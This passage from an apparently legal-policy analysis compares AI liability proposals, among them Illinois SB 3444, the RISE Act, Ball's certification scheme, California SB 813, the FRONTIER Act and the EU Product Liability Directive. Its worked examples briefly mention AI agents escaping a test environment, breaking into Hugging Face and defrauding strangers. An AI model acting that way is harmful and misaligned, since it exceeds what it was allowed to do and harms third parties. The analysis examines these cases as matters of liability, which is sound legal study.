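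The bill's thresholds for people and property are also separate. If an autonomous attack killed 120 people, slightly injured 500 and caused $300 million of property damage, only the deaths would be a critical harm on a literal reading. The slightly injured and the owners of the damaged buildings could sue the developer, but the families of the dead could not. Judges might try hard to avoid this result, though they would find little support in the bill's text.

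The definition also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. If a model carried out 100,000 separate frauds of $10,000 each, its developer could argue that the $1 billion total was one critical harm. If that argument succeeded, each victim would lose a claim that would have been available had there been fewer victims.

### The companies' positions and the fate of the bill

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in the spring of 2026. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its Global Affairs team, testified that federal regulation was essential to avoid a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements, and that state laws could be effective if they led towards harmonisation with federal rules. A spokesperson added that approaches like this one reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Both statements, reported by PPC Land, give reasons for uniform safety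 rules, but neither gives a reason to make a careless developer immune.

In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said that OpenAI had been silent about that provision and that some people had taken the silence for an endorsement. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces her statement from the publication Transformer. Her explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 3444, because the bill requires documents only from developers that want the shield and would have almost nothing left without it.

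Anthropic opposed the bill in April. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Fortune that transparency legislation should ensure accountability and not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". "All" is an exaggeration, because the bill sets high thresholds and makes an exception for recklessness. Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261, which combined public safety plans and incident reports with liability for serious harm to children.

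The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, also opposed SB 3444. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, saw no reason to reduce the liability of existing AI companies and cited the group's own poll, in which 90% of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting them. The question, as he described it, was about exempting companies from liability in general, so some respondents might have answered differently about a conditional shield.

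Law professor Anat Lior told Fortune that the defendant's state of mind usually does not matter for highly dangerous activities, so a test of intent or recklessness sets a very low bar. This standard is even lower than ordinary negligence. Gabriel Weil, also a law professor, called the bill "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a weak requirement.

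The exchange looks even worse because Illinois could have required similar documents, and required developers to follow them, without giving up anyone's right to sue. California and New York had already passed transparency laws for frontier developers in 2025.

In April, Cunningham wrote to Politico that the final version of his bill was highly unlikely to include sweeping liability relief, and that Illinois would continue to hold companies responsible for negligence. The text he had introduced would not have done so for the largest harms. The legislative history in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026) shows a committee deadline that moved from 27 March to 24 April, then to 15 May and 22 May. On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments committee, where it had started, and that was still the last recorded action in mid-June 2026. The history contains no vote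 on the bill, which could in principle return before the 2025–2026 General Assembly ends.

Illinois instead enacted SB 315, the successor to SB 3261. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Large developers must publish a safety framework and hire outside auditors to check that they follow it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the mandatory audit among the features that go beyond the California and New York laws. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

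An amendment to SB 315 states that the act does not let private citizens sue. The factories in the example therefore could not sue for a breach of the act itself, but the amendment does not by itself shield developers from the factories' negligence claim.

### The RISE Act and professional users

The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, makes a developer immune from civil liability for errors that its AI product makes while a "learned professional" is using it to serve a client. The immunity covers everyday professional work, however small the loss. A learned professional has specialised training and a licence, owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgement when using tools. Doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers are the usual examples.

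Lummis argued that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differences between states discourage investment. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) also stresses that the bill does not grant blanket immunity, because developers have to disclose how their products work and professionals remain responsible for their advice. Leaving that responsibility with professionals makes some sense, because a doctor can examine the patient and is often better placed than the developer to notice that an answer does not fit.

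The bill protects more companies than its title suggests, because its definition of "developer" includes anyone who modifies an AI product or sells it under their own brand, even if another company built the underlying model. A start-up that puts its logo on a legal research tool powered by a frontier model could claim the immunity, and so could the company that trained the model.

An "error" includes any false, misleading or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. It also includes a failure to do something that the product represents itself as able to do. Negligence claims would otherwise be strongest for foreseeable errors, so the immunity blocks the most promising claims under existing law as well as the doubtful ones.

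#### Conditions and exceptions

Before deployment, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification. The model card describes the training data sources, test methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards, at least as rigorously as the developer's industry peers do. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the system prompt (text the model receives before the user's first question), any guiding document used in training, and the guidance for people who rate the model's answers. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failure modes.

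These conditions are stricter than those in SB 3444. The developer may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing. The documents would be useful to deployers and might also help claimants' lawyers.

The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The test applies to the developer's acts and omissions, so a claimant would not have to show that the developer was reckless about a particular kind of disaster.

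The developer must also update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. VentureBeat reports that the developer loses the shield if it misses this deadline, but under the bill's text, missing the deadline removes the shield only if the delay caused a harm that occurred after the deadline. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that its tool confuses two drugs, and does not update its documents in time. A patient harmed by the tool on 20 March cannot rely on this rule and would have to show that leaving the tool in use was reckless. A patient harmed on 10 April can rely on it, but only by proving that an updated document would have prevented the injury, for instance because the doctor would have read it.

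Because the bill is federal, it also has a preemption clause, which bars state-law claims for errors arising from professional use when the developer qualifies for immunity. The clause does not bar claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use. A patient who gets a wrong answer about her medication from a chatbot at home can therefore still sue the developer, but she cannot if the same answer reaches her through her doctor.

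#### Where the loss goes

Suppose the tool misses a dangerous drug interaction and a patient suffers $3 million of harm. A jury finds that the developer was 70% at fault for poor testing and the doctor 30% at fault for not checking. Under ordinary law, the developer's share is $2.1 million and the doctor's is $0.9 million.

If the developer is immune, who pays depends on the state. In some states a claimant can collect the whole sum from any defendant who shares the fault, so the doctor or the doctor's insurer would pay $3 million. In others each defendant pays only its own share. If the court still assigns 70% of the fault to the developer, the doctor pays $0.9 million and the patient bears the remaining $2.1 million.

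Now suppose the doctor took reasonable care, but the error was too subtle to catch. The RISE Act does not change professionals' existing duties, so the doctor is not liable. The developer is immune, so the patient bears the entire $3 million loss, even though the developer's carelessness caused it. Lummis' assurance that professionals are "ultimately responsible" does not help this patient, because being responsible for advice does not make a professional liable without fault. Such cases may become more common if AI tools rely on more data than a professional can realistically check.

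The patient's lawyer could also argue that the immunity does not apply if the doctor approved the tool's output without reading it. A learned professional, by definition, exercises independent judgement when using tools, and perhaps nobody did so in that case. Showing that the doctor was thoroughly careless would then help the patient's case against the developer.

The immunity also blocks claims by people who never hired a professional. It requires the professional to have been serving a client, but the person suing need not be that client. If an engineer uses an AI tool to design a client's balcony and the balcony falls on a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue the engineer but not the developer.

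A hospital could try to protect itself with a contract in which the developer promises to reimburse it for errors. But the bill might bar a claim on that promise too, because the claim would arise under state law and concern an error in professional use, and the bill has no exception for contracts. A court might well treat a voluntary promise differently, but the hospital could not count on that.

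The RISE Act would have taken effect on 1 December 2025, but Congress did not pass it. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still listed the bill in the Senate commerce committee in June 2026.

### The Treasury Secretary's refusal and Amodei's waiver

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed any liability shield for AI companies. He told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not give the labs "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He called liability the best safeguard because it would make companies answer for what they build. He urged both chambers not to consider a waiver.

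*If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he made a similar argument on CNBC. He said that some people at the labs were warning of a 10% chance of extinction while the labs wanted the government to relieve them of liability. He also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. These remarks make it harder for a bill like the RISE Act to win the administration's support, though they do not bind Congress or the courts.

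The labs may not have asked for what Bessent refused. His testimony came days after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked on voluntary standards. He probably meant a waiver of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Rival companies that agree to delay their products could face an antitrust case even if their motive is safety.

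Such a waiver would protect the companies from claims that they had colluded, but not from claims by people injured by their models. A legislator who agrees with Bessent could therefore still grant Amodei's request, and the 400 factories would keep their $2 billion claim. FedScoop also mentions OpenAI's earlier support for the Illinois bill, which did include a shield of the kind Bessent described, but OpenAI had disavowed that shield by September.

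## Protection through certification or federal preemption

A developer can escape much of its liability without a statute that declares it immune. It can earn protection by passing an outside inspection, or Congress can pass a safety law that preempts, or displaces, state law. Because negligence and product liability are mostly state law, a federal statute about testing or disclosure could end a victim's claim.

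### Dean Ball's certification scheme

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was then a fellow at an organisation called Fathom, proposed the first route in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His scheme has seven steps:

1. A legislature authorises a government commission to license private bodies that set safety and security standards. Applicants need technical and legal credibility and independence from the industry.
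2. A developer that wants protection chooses one of these bodies and applies for certification. Nobody has to join.
3. The private body audits the developer once a year against its published standards.
4. A certified developer is not liable in tort when other people misuse its model and cause harm.
5. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. The private body can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks the standards.
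7. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke the licence of a negligent one, in which case all its clients lose their protection.

Ball's scheme requires more of developers than SB 3444, which mainly required them to publish documents. Its protection is narrower, because it covers only misuse by others. A developer remains liable for harm from its own internal use of a model. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from a test environment and defrauds strangers, and thinks its developer should probably be liable. Hugging Face could therefore still sue OpenAI. The 400 factories might keep their claim too, since the logistics company only gave its agent an ordinary task. The developer would reply that letting an agent run a network unsupervised was itself misuse.

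Ball wants the shield because he sees AI as a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. If a fraudster cheats thousands of people by phone, the victims cannot sue the phone company. He also doubts that foreseeability can limit a developer's liability, because almost every human act involves intelligence and it is hard to say which misuses of it would be unforeseeable.

But a claimant must prove carelessness as well as foreseeability, so a developer that took reasonable precautions would not be liable for every crime committed with its model. The phone analogy is also weak because phone companies do not normally listen to calls and refuse to connect the criminal ones, whereas Ball's own list of safeguards for frontier developers includes monitoring for illicit requests. The analogy works better for models with freely downloadable weights, because their developers usually cannot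 see how people use them.

### What happened to the shield in SB 813

California came close to trying something like this with Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 bill, SB 813. The state attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and certification would give the developer an affirmative defence against certain civil claims, a protection that the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill, which explains its resemblance to Ball's scheme.

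Governor Gavin Newsom signed a very different version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), on 9 September 2026. The act requires California's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, but no developer has to hire one. It drops the affirmative defence. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

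The final act therefore contains no liability protection. A judge cannot dismiss a claim merely because the developer passed an audit, but a jury can consider the audit as evidence. Courts would probably have allowed this anyway, since they already consider industry practice. The wording also allows claimants to use audits, so a claimant could cite one that found a flaw the developer then ignored. The act also states that failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself create liability.

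### Testing the exchange

Under the original SB 813 or Ball's scheme, the public gives up some legal claims in return for closer oversight. Whether that is a good exchange depends first on what the certifier can see. Ball proposes annual audits but observes that developers update their models almost weekly, so about fifty updates could pass between audits unless the certifier monitors the developer continuously. He hopes AI will make such monitoring easier.

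The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending US House bill, is more demanding. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier would report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding of adequate safety no longer holds. California's act gives verifiers no right of access, so they would have to negotiate access with the developer.

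The conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their own certifiers is harder to fix. California's verifiers may charge the companies they assess a reasonable market rate, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the verifier still wants the developer to hire it again next year. Ball suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff come from the industry. His main safeguard is the seventh step, because a developer that chooses a lax certifier could lose its protection because of another client's accident. But this threat becomes less credible as a certifier grows. If one body certifies four of the five largest developers and is negligent about one, revoking its licence would also expose the three careful ones to lawsuits, so the commission might hesitate to do it.

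Evaluators can depend on developers in other ways. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that the research organisation METR investigated the Hugging Face intrusion using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the attackers. An evaluator without such help might have been unable to do the work, though accepting it doesn't mean METR's findings were biased.

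Standards also have to be updated as models change. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence once new technology makes its methods obsolete. The California agency must review its criteria "regularly", with no deadline. Ball expects competition between certifiers to produce better methods. It could just as easily produce cheaper ones, since every certifier offers developers the same legal protection, though a respected certificate might also attract customers.

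#### The victim of a certified model

Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to break into a hospital's computers and causes $30 million of damage. The criminal has no money, but the hospital can prove that the developer carelessly failed to fix a known way around its safeguards. Under ordinary negligence law, the developer might have to pay if the court accepts that it owed a duty and that the criminal's act did not break the chain of causation. Under Ball's scheme, the hospital gets nothing from the developer unless the carelessness was gross. The commission might later punish the certifier, but that would not compensate the hospital.

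The scheme also creates no claim against the certifier. The FRONTIER Act would expressly bar most such claims for catastrophic harm. Licensed verifiers would be immune unless the claimant proved by clear and convincing evidence that their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Even if a verifier had lied about the model that wrecked the 400 factories, the factory owners could not sue the verifier, because they suffered only property damage. They could still sue the developer, whom the bill does not make immune. If a legislature combined this provision with Ball's safe harbour, victims of misuse might be able to sue only the misuser.

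One of Ball's two softer versions limits the safe harbour to harm below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that threshold, the developer would either have no protection or be presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. SB 3444, by contrast, protected developers only once harm reached $1 billion.

In the other version, the rebuttable presumption replaces the safe harbour for every claim. The hospital could then recover its $30 million by proving carelessness. It already has to prove that under ordinary law, so the presumption would change little unless courts demanded stronger evidence to rebut it. Ball accepts that some developers might not bother to join on those terms.

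#### Oversight before the harm

The best reply to these arguments is that a certifier can object before anyone gets hurt, and the hospital would rather avoid the break-in than be compensated for it. Tort law acts after an injury, and most cases end in dismissal or settlement without establishing what reasonable care requires of other companies. Ball adds that only about half of the money awarded in tort litigation reaches victims. By contrast, an outside examiner with access to OpenAI's test environment might have asked whether it was isolated well enough before the company relaxed its other safeguards.

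This is a strong argument for inspections but a weaker one for the shield, because a legislature can require inspections without granting immunity. Illinois' SB 315 makes large developers hire auditors and gives them no immunity in return, and the FRONTIER Act would do much the same nationally. Insurers could also inspect developers as a condition of coverage. Even half of an award would be more than the hospital would receive from a certified developer.

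Ball could answer that a legislature may lack the votes to require audits. California's act fits his argument, since it offers voluntary audits but gives developers little legal reason to buy one. A limited shield might then be justified if the audit is demanding enough to prevent more harm than the claims blocked by the shield would have compensated. There is no evidence yet on whether it would be that demanding.

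Ball no longer seems to think the shield is urgent. Later in 2025, he wrote in *Be It Enacted*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that common-law liability would probably serve the country well for the next few years, "and perhaps much longer", though it might eventually need profound changes. One stated purpose of the accompanying draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, is "to clarify and reinforce the common law". The draft also takes the second route, federal preemption, by barring states from enacting several kinds of AI-specific law for three years.

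### How a safety statute can block a lawsuit

Federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict. Under express preemption, Congress specifies in the statute which state laws it displaces. Under implied preemption, a court may infer that Congress displaced a state law because a company cannot obey both the state and federal laws, because the state rule would frustrate the purpose of the federal one, or because federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for the states. A savings clause lists state laws that Congress wants to keep.

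A federal act could set safety tests for frontier models and forbid states to impose any "requirement" that differs from them. If a hospital then sued a developer, claiming that a careful developer would have run one more test, the developer could argue that the act bars the claim. Even if no state legislature had required that test, a verdict for the hospital would in effect make it a state requirement.

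The Supreme Court accepted an argument like this in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a balloon catheter that burst during a heart procedure. Federal law barred state "requirements" for medical devices that differed from the federal ones, and the Court held that "requirements" included duties under tort law. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court had allowed a claim over a boat engine without a propeller guard. The federal boating statute in that case displaced only a state "law or regulation", and it had a savings clause for common-law liability.

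These differences matter for AI bills that seem to concern only regulation. A document published by the Senate Commerce Committee argues that a proposed ban on states "regulating" AI would also have blocked wrongful death and product liability suits, no matter how avoidable the harm was. That fear is reasonable after *Riegel*, but *Sprietsma* suggests that whether a ban blocks such suits depends on its exact wording.

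Federal law can bar a tort claim even when the statute has a savings clause, which is meant to preserve such claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. The federal statute provided that meeting a federal standard did not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. The Court still barred her claim, because the regulator had deliberately let manufacturers choose between several kinds of restraint and the lawsuit would have removed that choice. If an AI regulator deliberately offered developers a choice of safeguards, claims that a developer should have used a particular one could be barred for the same reason. A standard that only sets a minimum is less likely to bar claims, since a developer can satisfy both a jury and the regulator by doing more than the minimum.

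### The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925)

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. As introduced, the bill would require developers with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year. The verifiers described above are for even larger companies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

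The bill bars states from enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Its savings clause preserves laws protecting minors, most regulation of deployers, and generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. It does not mention the common law. The phrase "other requirement" resembles the wording in *Riegel*, but negligence is neither new nor aimed at AI developers, so most ordinary claims should survive.

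| Claim against the developer | In a covered area? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| It contained its agents carelessly, and they broke into another company | No | Survives |
| The design of its chatbot led to a child's death | No | Survives |
| It failed to warn the public about tests predicting a catastrophic cyberattack | Yes, disclosure | Probably survives as ordinary negligence, but the developer can contest it |
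| It should have hired outsiders to test for catastrophic risks | Yes, auditing | The same |
| It broke a new state statute that makes developers report catastrophic incidents and lets victims sue | Yes, reporting | Barred |

Implied preemption is a further risk because the savings clause limits only how courts read "this section", not the rest of the bill. A developer could argue, following *Geier*, that a federally licensed verifier had found its safeguards acceptable under a test weighing a model's benefits against its risks, and that a jury should not repeat that assessment. The argument looks fairly weak because the bill sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks and nowhere treats a verifier's approval as the most the law can require.

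Congress could remove much of the doubt with a few words. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a different bill with a savings clause that applies to all its provisions and protects any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law".

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act. The law firm McGuireWoods read that draft as leaving common-law claims intact. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft's "sweeping preemption of state AI laws" made it net-negative. These views are compatible, because a bill can preempt many state AI statutes without preempting negligence claims.

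Individuals could not sue a developer for breaking the FRONTIER Act itself. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in could enforce the disclosure, auditing and reporting duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. Only the federal attorney general could enforce an emergency order suspending or restricting a model, and the maximum penalty for breaking one would be $10 million a day. The act could still help injured people indirectly, because developers would have to publish redacted audit reports, and a report of a danger that the developer ignored would be useful evidence in a negligence case.

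### Anthropic's AEGIS draft

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act, among lawmakers. The draft develops ideas from Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which would have developers test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay their own evaluators if the fee did not depend on the outcome. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Unlike under the FRONTIER Act, the department would then have to ask a federal judge to halt the model.

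The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. These are the same three subjects as in the FRONTIER Act, so failure-to-warn claims would again be among the most exposed to preemption. How exposed they are depends on whether the draft displaces "laws" or "requirements", and on what its savings clause covers, if it has one. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), from 5 November, still describes the bill as an early, private draft. Public accounts mention neither a liability shield nor a right for individuals to sue, and they leave the bill's effect on common-law claims unclear.

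The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Bullock called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there is a strong federal law. By that standard, it is fair to ask whether the company's draft is strong enough to justify displacing state law.

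### The Senate's "duty of care"

Senators have been negotiating a third bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* names John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz as its drafters. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce it within a week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go.

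Senate negotiators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They call this a "duty of care", the same term used for the first element of negligence. In negligence law, a breach of that duty lets injured people sue, whereas the Senate's version, as reported, would give a government official the power to demand proof.

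Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. The press accounts do not establish whether it would override common-law claims or whether individuals could sue under the new federal duty. If the final text overrides only AI-specific statutes, the hospital keeps its negligence claim and might use a breach of the federal duty as evidence. If it overrides every state safety requirement for frontier models and gives individuals no right to sue, the hospital could lose its $30 million claim even though the law imposes a duty of care on the developer.

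## Laws that impose liability unless a defence applies

The European Union already imposes liability by default through its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The directive entitles people harmed by a defective product to compensation from its manufacturer, unless the manufacturer proves one of the exemptions the directive lists. Comparable rules in the United States are only bills, drafts and model texts.

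### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their own laws into line with the directive. Germany's justice ministry, for instance, published its draft law in September 2025. The new rules cover products that reach the market after the deadline, while older products stay under a 1985 directive that does not mention software. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there cannot enforce the new directive directly against a private company. Courts must still read existing national law in line with it where the wording allows, and the state may owe compensation.

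Software is a product under the new directive, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The preamble names AI systems and treats their providers as manufacturers, so European claimants should not have to litigate the "software based service" argument that OpenAI makes in California. A model built into another company's product counts as a component, and its developer can be liable together with that company.

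Suppose a start-up sells a household assistant built on a frontier model. The assistant switches on an oven with a plastic tray inside, and the fire injures the owner and destroys her flat. She can claim against the start-up, and against the model's developer if the model itself was defective.

Bad advice from a chatbot is a harder case. The preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim over a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. The case resembles *Winter*, the American case about the mushroom guide. A developer could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is also just information, and the claimant would reply that the software producing it had malfunctioned. The directive does not settle which argument is right.

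#### Proving a defect

The owner of the flat must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable use, cybersecurity and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale, among other things. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would not protect the start-up from liability because, according to the preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The release of a better model a month later does not make the old one defective.

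Most of the evidence will be in the companies' hands. Once the owner has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order them to disclose relevant material such as logs and test results. It must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
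- The damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

An assistant that turns on the oven in an empty kitchen at three in the morning probably meets the last test. If the damage is typical of the defect, the court also presumes the causal link. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the owner only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. This could matter a lot in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact rather than just find it more probable than not. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

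People may sue mainly to get documents or a settlement. The directive guards against this by requiring courts to find a claim plausible before ordering disclosure, to limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and to protect trade secrets. In most European countries, losing claimants also pay much of the winner's legal costs, which discourages weak suits more than American practice does. How well the safeguards work will depend on how much evidence judges require before they call a claim plausible.

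#### The exemptions

A defendant has to prove any exemption it relies on. These matter most for AI developers:

- It did not place the product on the market or put it into service.
- The defect probably arose after the product reached the market.
- The defect results from complying with legal requirements.
- It made only a component, and the defect comes from the design of the finished product.
- The state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

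The first exemption would probably protect a developer whose model never left internal testing, as was the case for some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The second is much weaker for software than for simple appliances, because it does not cover defects caused by updates, or by missing safety updates, while the manufacturer still controls the product.

Lawyers call the last exemption the development-risk defence, and it could be important for models whose behaviour surprises even their developers. Suppose no researcher had ever seen a model use an oven to warm a kitchen. To use the defence, the developer would have to prove that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the problem. Showing that its own engineers had missed it would not be enough.

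The relevant knowledge also includes discoveries made while the manufacturer controls the product, and the ability to update it counts as control. The developer of a hosted model could hardly use the defence for a second such fire after reports of the first. Weights that strangers have downloaded are probably outside the developer's control, so only knowledge at the time of release would count. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence under the old directive. Member states can keep such rules, and can add new ones for specific categories of product if they show a public interest, so a country could try to remove the defence for frontier models.

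The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside commercial activity. This exemption protects hobbyists and many academics, but a large company that releases weights to attract customers would have trouble relying on it. The directive also does not reduce a manufacturer's liability merely because a third party contributed to the damage. If a hacker exploits a security flaw in the assistant to start the fire, the start-up can still owe the full amount. But the owner must prove that the flaw was a defect, so the directive does not make a developer liable for every crime committed with its model.

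#### Losses outside the directive

Only individuals, and people or insurers who take over their rights, can claim. The directive covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. The owner can recover for her burns, lost earnings, flat and the family photos on her computer. She cannot recover the price of the assistant, or of a sewing machine she used only for her business.

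Business victims cannot recover compensation under these rules, so the 400 factories, the hospital and Hugging Face would have to sue under national tort law. The man who lost his work permit would have to do the same, because his loss is purely financial.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped both companies and individuals bring claims based on fault. It included rules on disclosure and a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that year. An injured consumer can therefore easily invoke Europe's default liability, but a company harmed by a stranger's AI agent must still rely on whichever country's negligence law applies.

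### The ARCH Act: strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is close to a mirror image of Illinois' SB 3444. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published it in July 2026 as a model bill, meaning a text that any state legislature can introduce. It declares frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity and makes developers strictly liable for any of these harms:

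- the death of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness of at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

The ARCH Act removes the need to prove negligence once the damage reaches $1 billion, the point at which SB 3444 would have barred many claims. The 400 factories could recover their $2 billion even if the developer had run every test a careful competitor would have run. If the damage were $900 million, they would have to prove negligence.

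Deaths and injuries count towards the threshold whether they come from one event or from all of a developer's models over twelve months. If separate accidents killed 60 people by June and 45 more by November, the families of the first 60 would have only ordinary claims in June but could gain a strict liability claim in November. The infrastructure trigger has no numerical threshold, so lawyers would probably argue first about whether a few hours without electricity is "significant".

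The bill covers companies that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run and that control a model capable of causing such a catastrophe. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, describes the models as exceeding the computing threshold. But the bill's text applies the threshold to the developer's training runs, so a company that has crossed it once could also be strictly liable for a smaller model.

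#### Why remove the need to prove fault?

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that care cannot make frontier development safe enough, and that victims cannot prove negligence when a few laboratories hold the evidence. The second argument seems stronger for small injuries than for those this bill covers. A catastrophe with a hundred deaths would attract official investigators and well-funded lawyers, whereas the owner of one burnt flat may struggle to find a lawyer. The first argument is more relevant to catastrophes, because it applies even when the evidence is available to everyone and shows that the developer was careful.

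The ARCH Act lists almost no defences, which is unusual even for strict liability. A developer cannot plead that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. It can still dispute that its model caused the harm, that the total harm reached a threshold, or that the claimant sued within six years of discovering the injury.

Causation would be the hardest issue where a user commits a crime. Suppose terrorists use a model to plan a pathogen attack that kills 300 people. The institute cites bioweapon assistance as an example of the harm it has in mind, so it evidently wants developers to pay in such cases. But the bill only requires that the model "caused" the harm and has no rule on criminal users. The developer would argue that the terrorists' decision broke the chain of causation, or that they could have found the same information in a textbook. Ball's objection that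 a developer should not answer for its users' crimes is stronger against this bill than against a negligence rule, because good safeguards would not be a defence.

Companies that release their weights have a related objection, since they cannot withdraw a dangerous model or block a malicious user. The bill makes them liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any deployment or derivative of a released model for five years. A developer might decide never to release weights on those terms. The reply is that an irreversible release calls for more care beforehand, and that the bill affects only a few very large developers. The foreseeability and five-year limits may not protect these companies, because the bill's general rule covers all catastrophic harm from a frontier model without either limit, and claimants would argue that it also applies to the original open model.

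Anyone who suffers catastrophic harm may sue, alone or in a class action. The wording is odd if read literally, because no one person can suffer a harm such as a hundred deaths, but a court would surely let each victim claim for their own share. The state attorney general can also seek injunctions and civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit where the harm involves critical infrastructure.

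### The Frontier AI Product Liability Act

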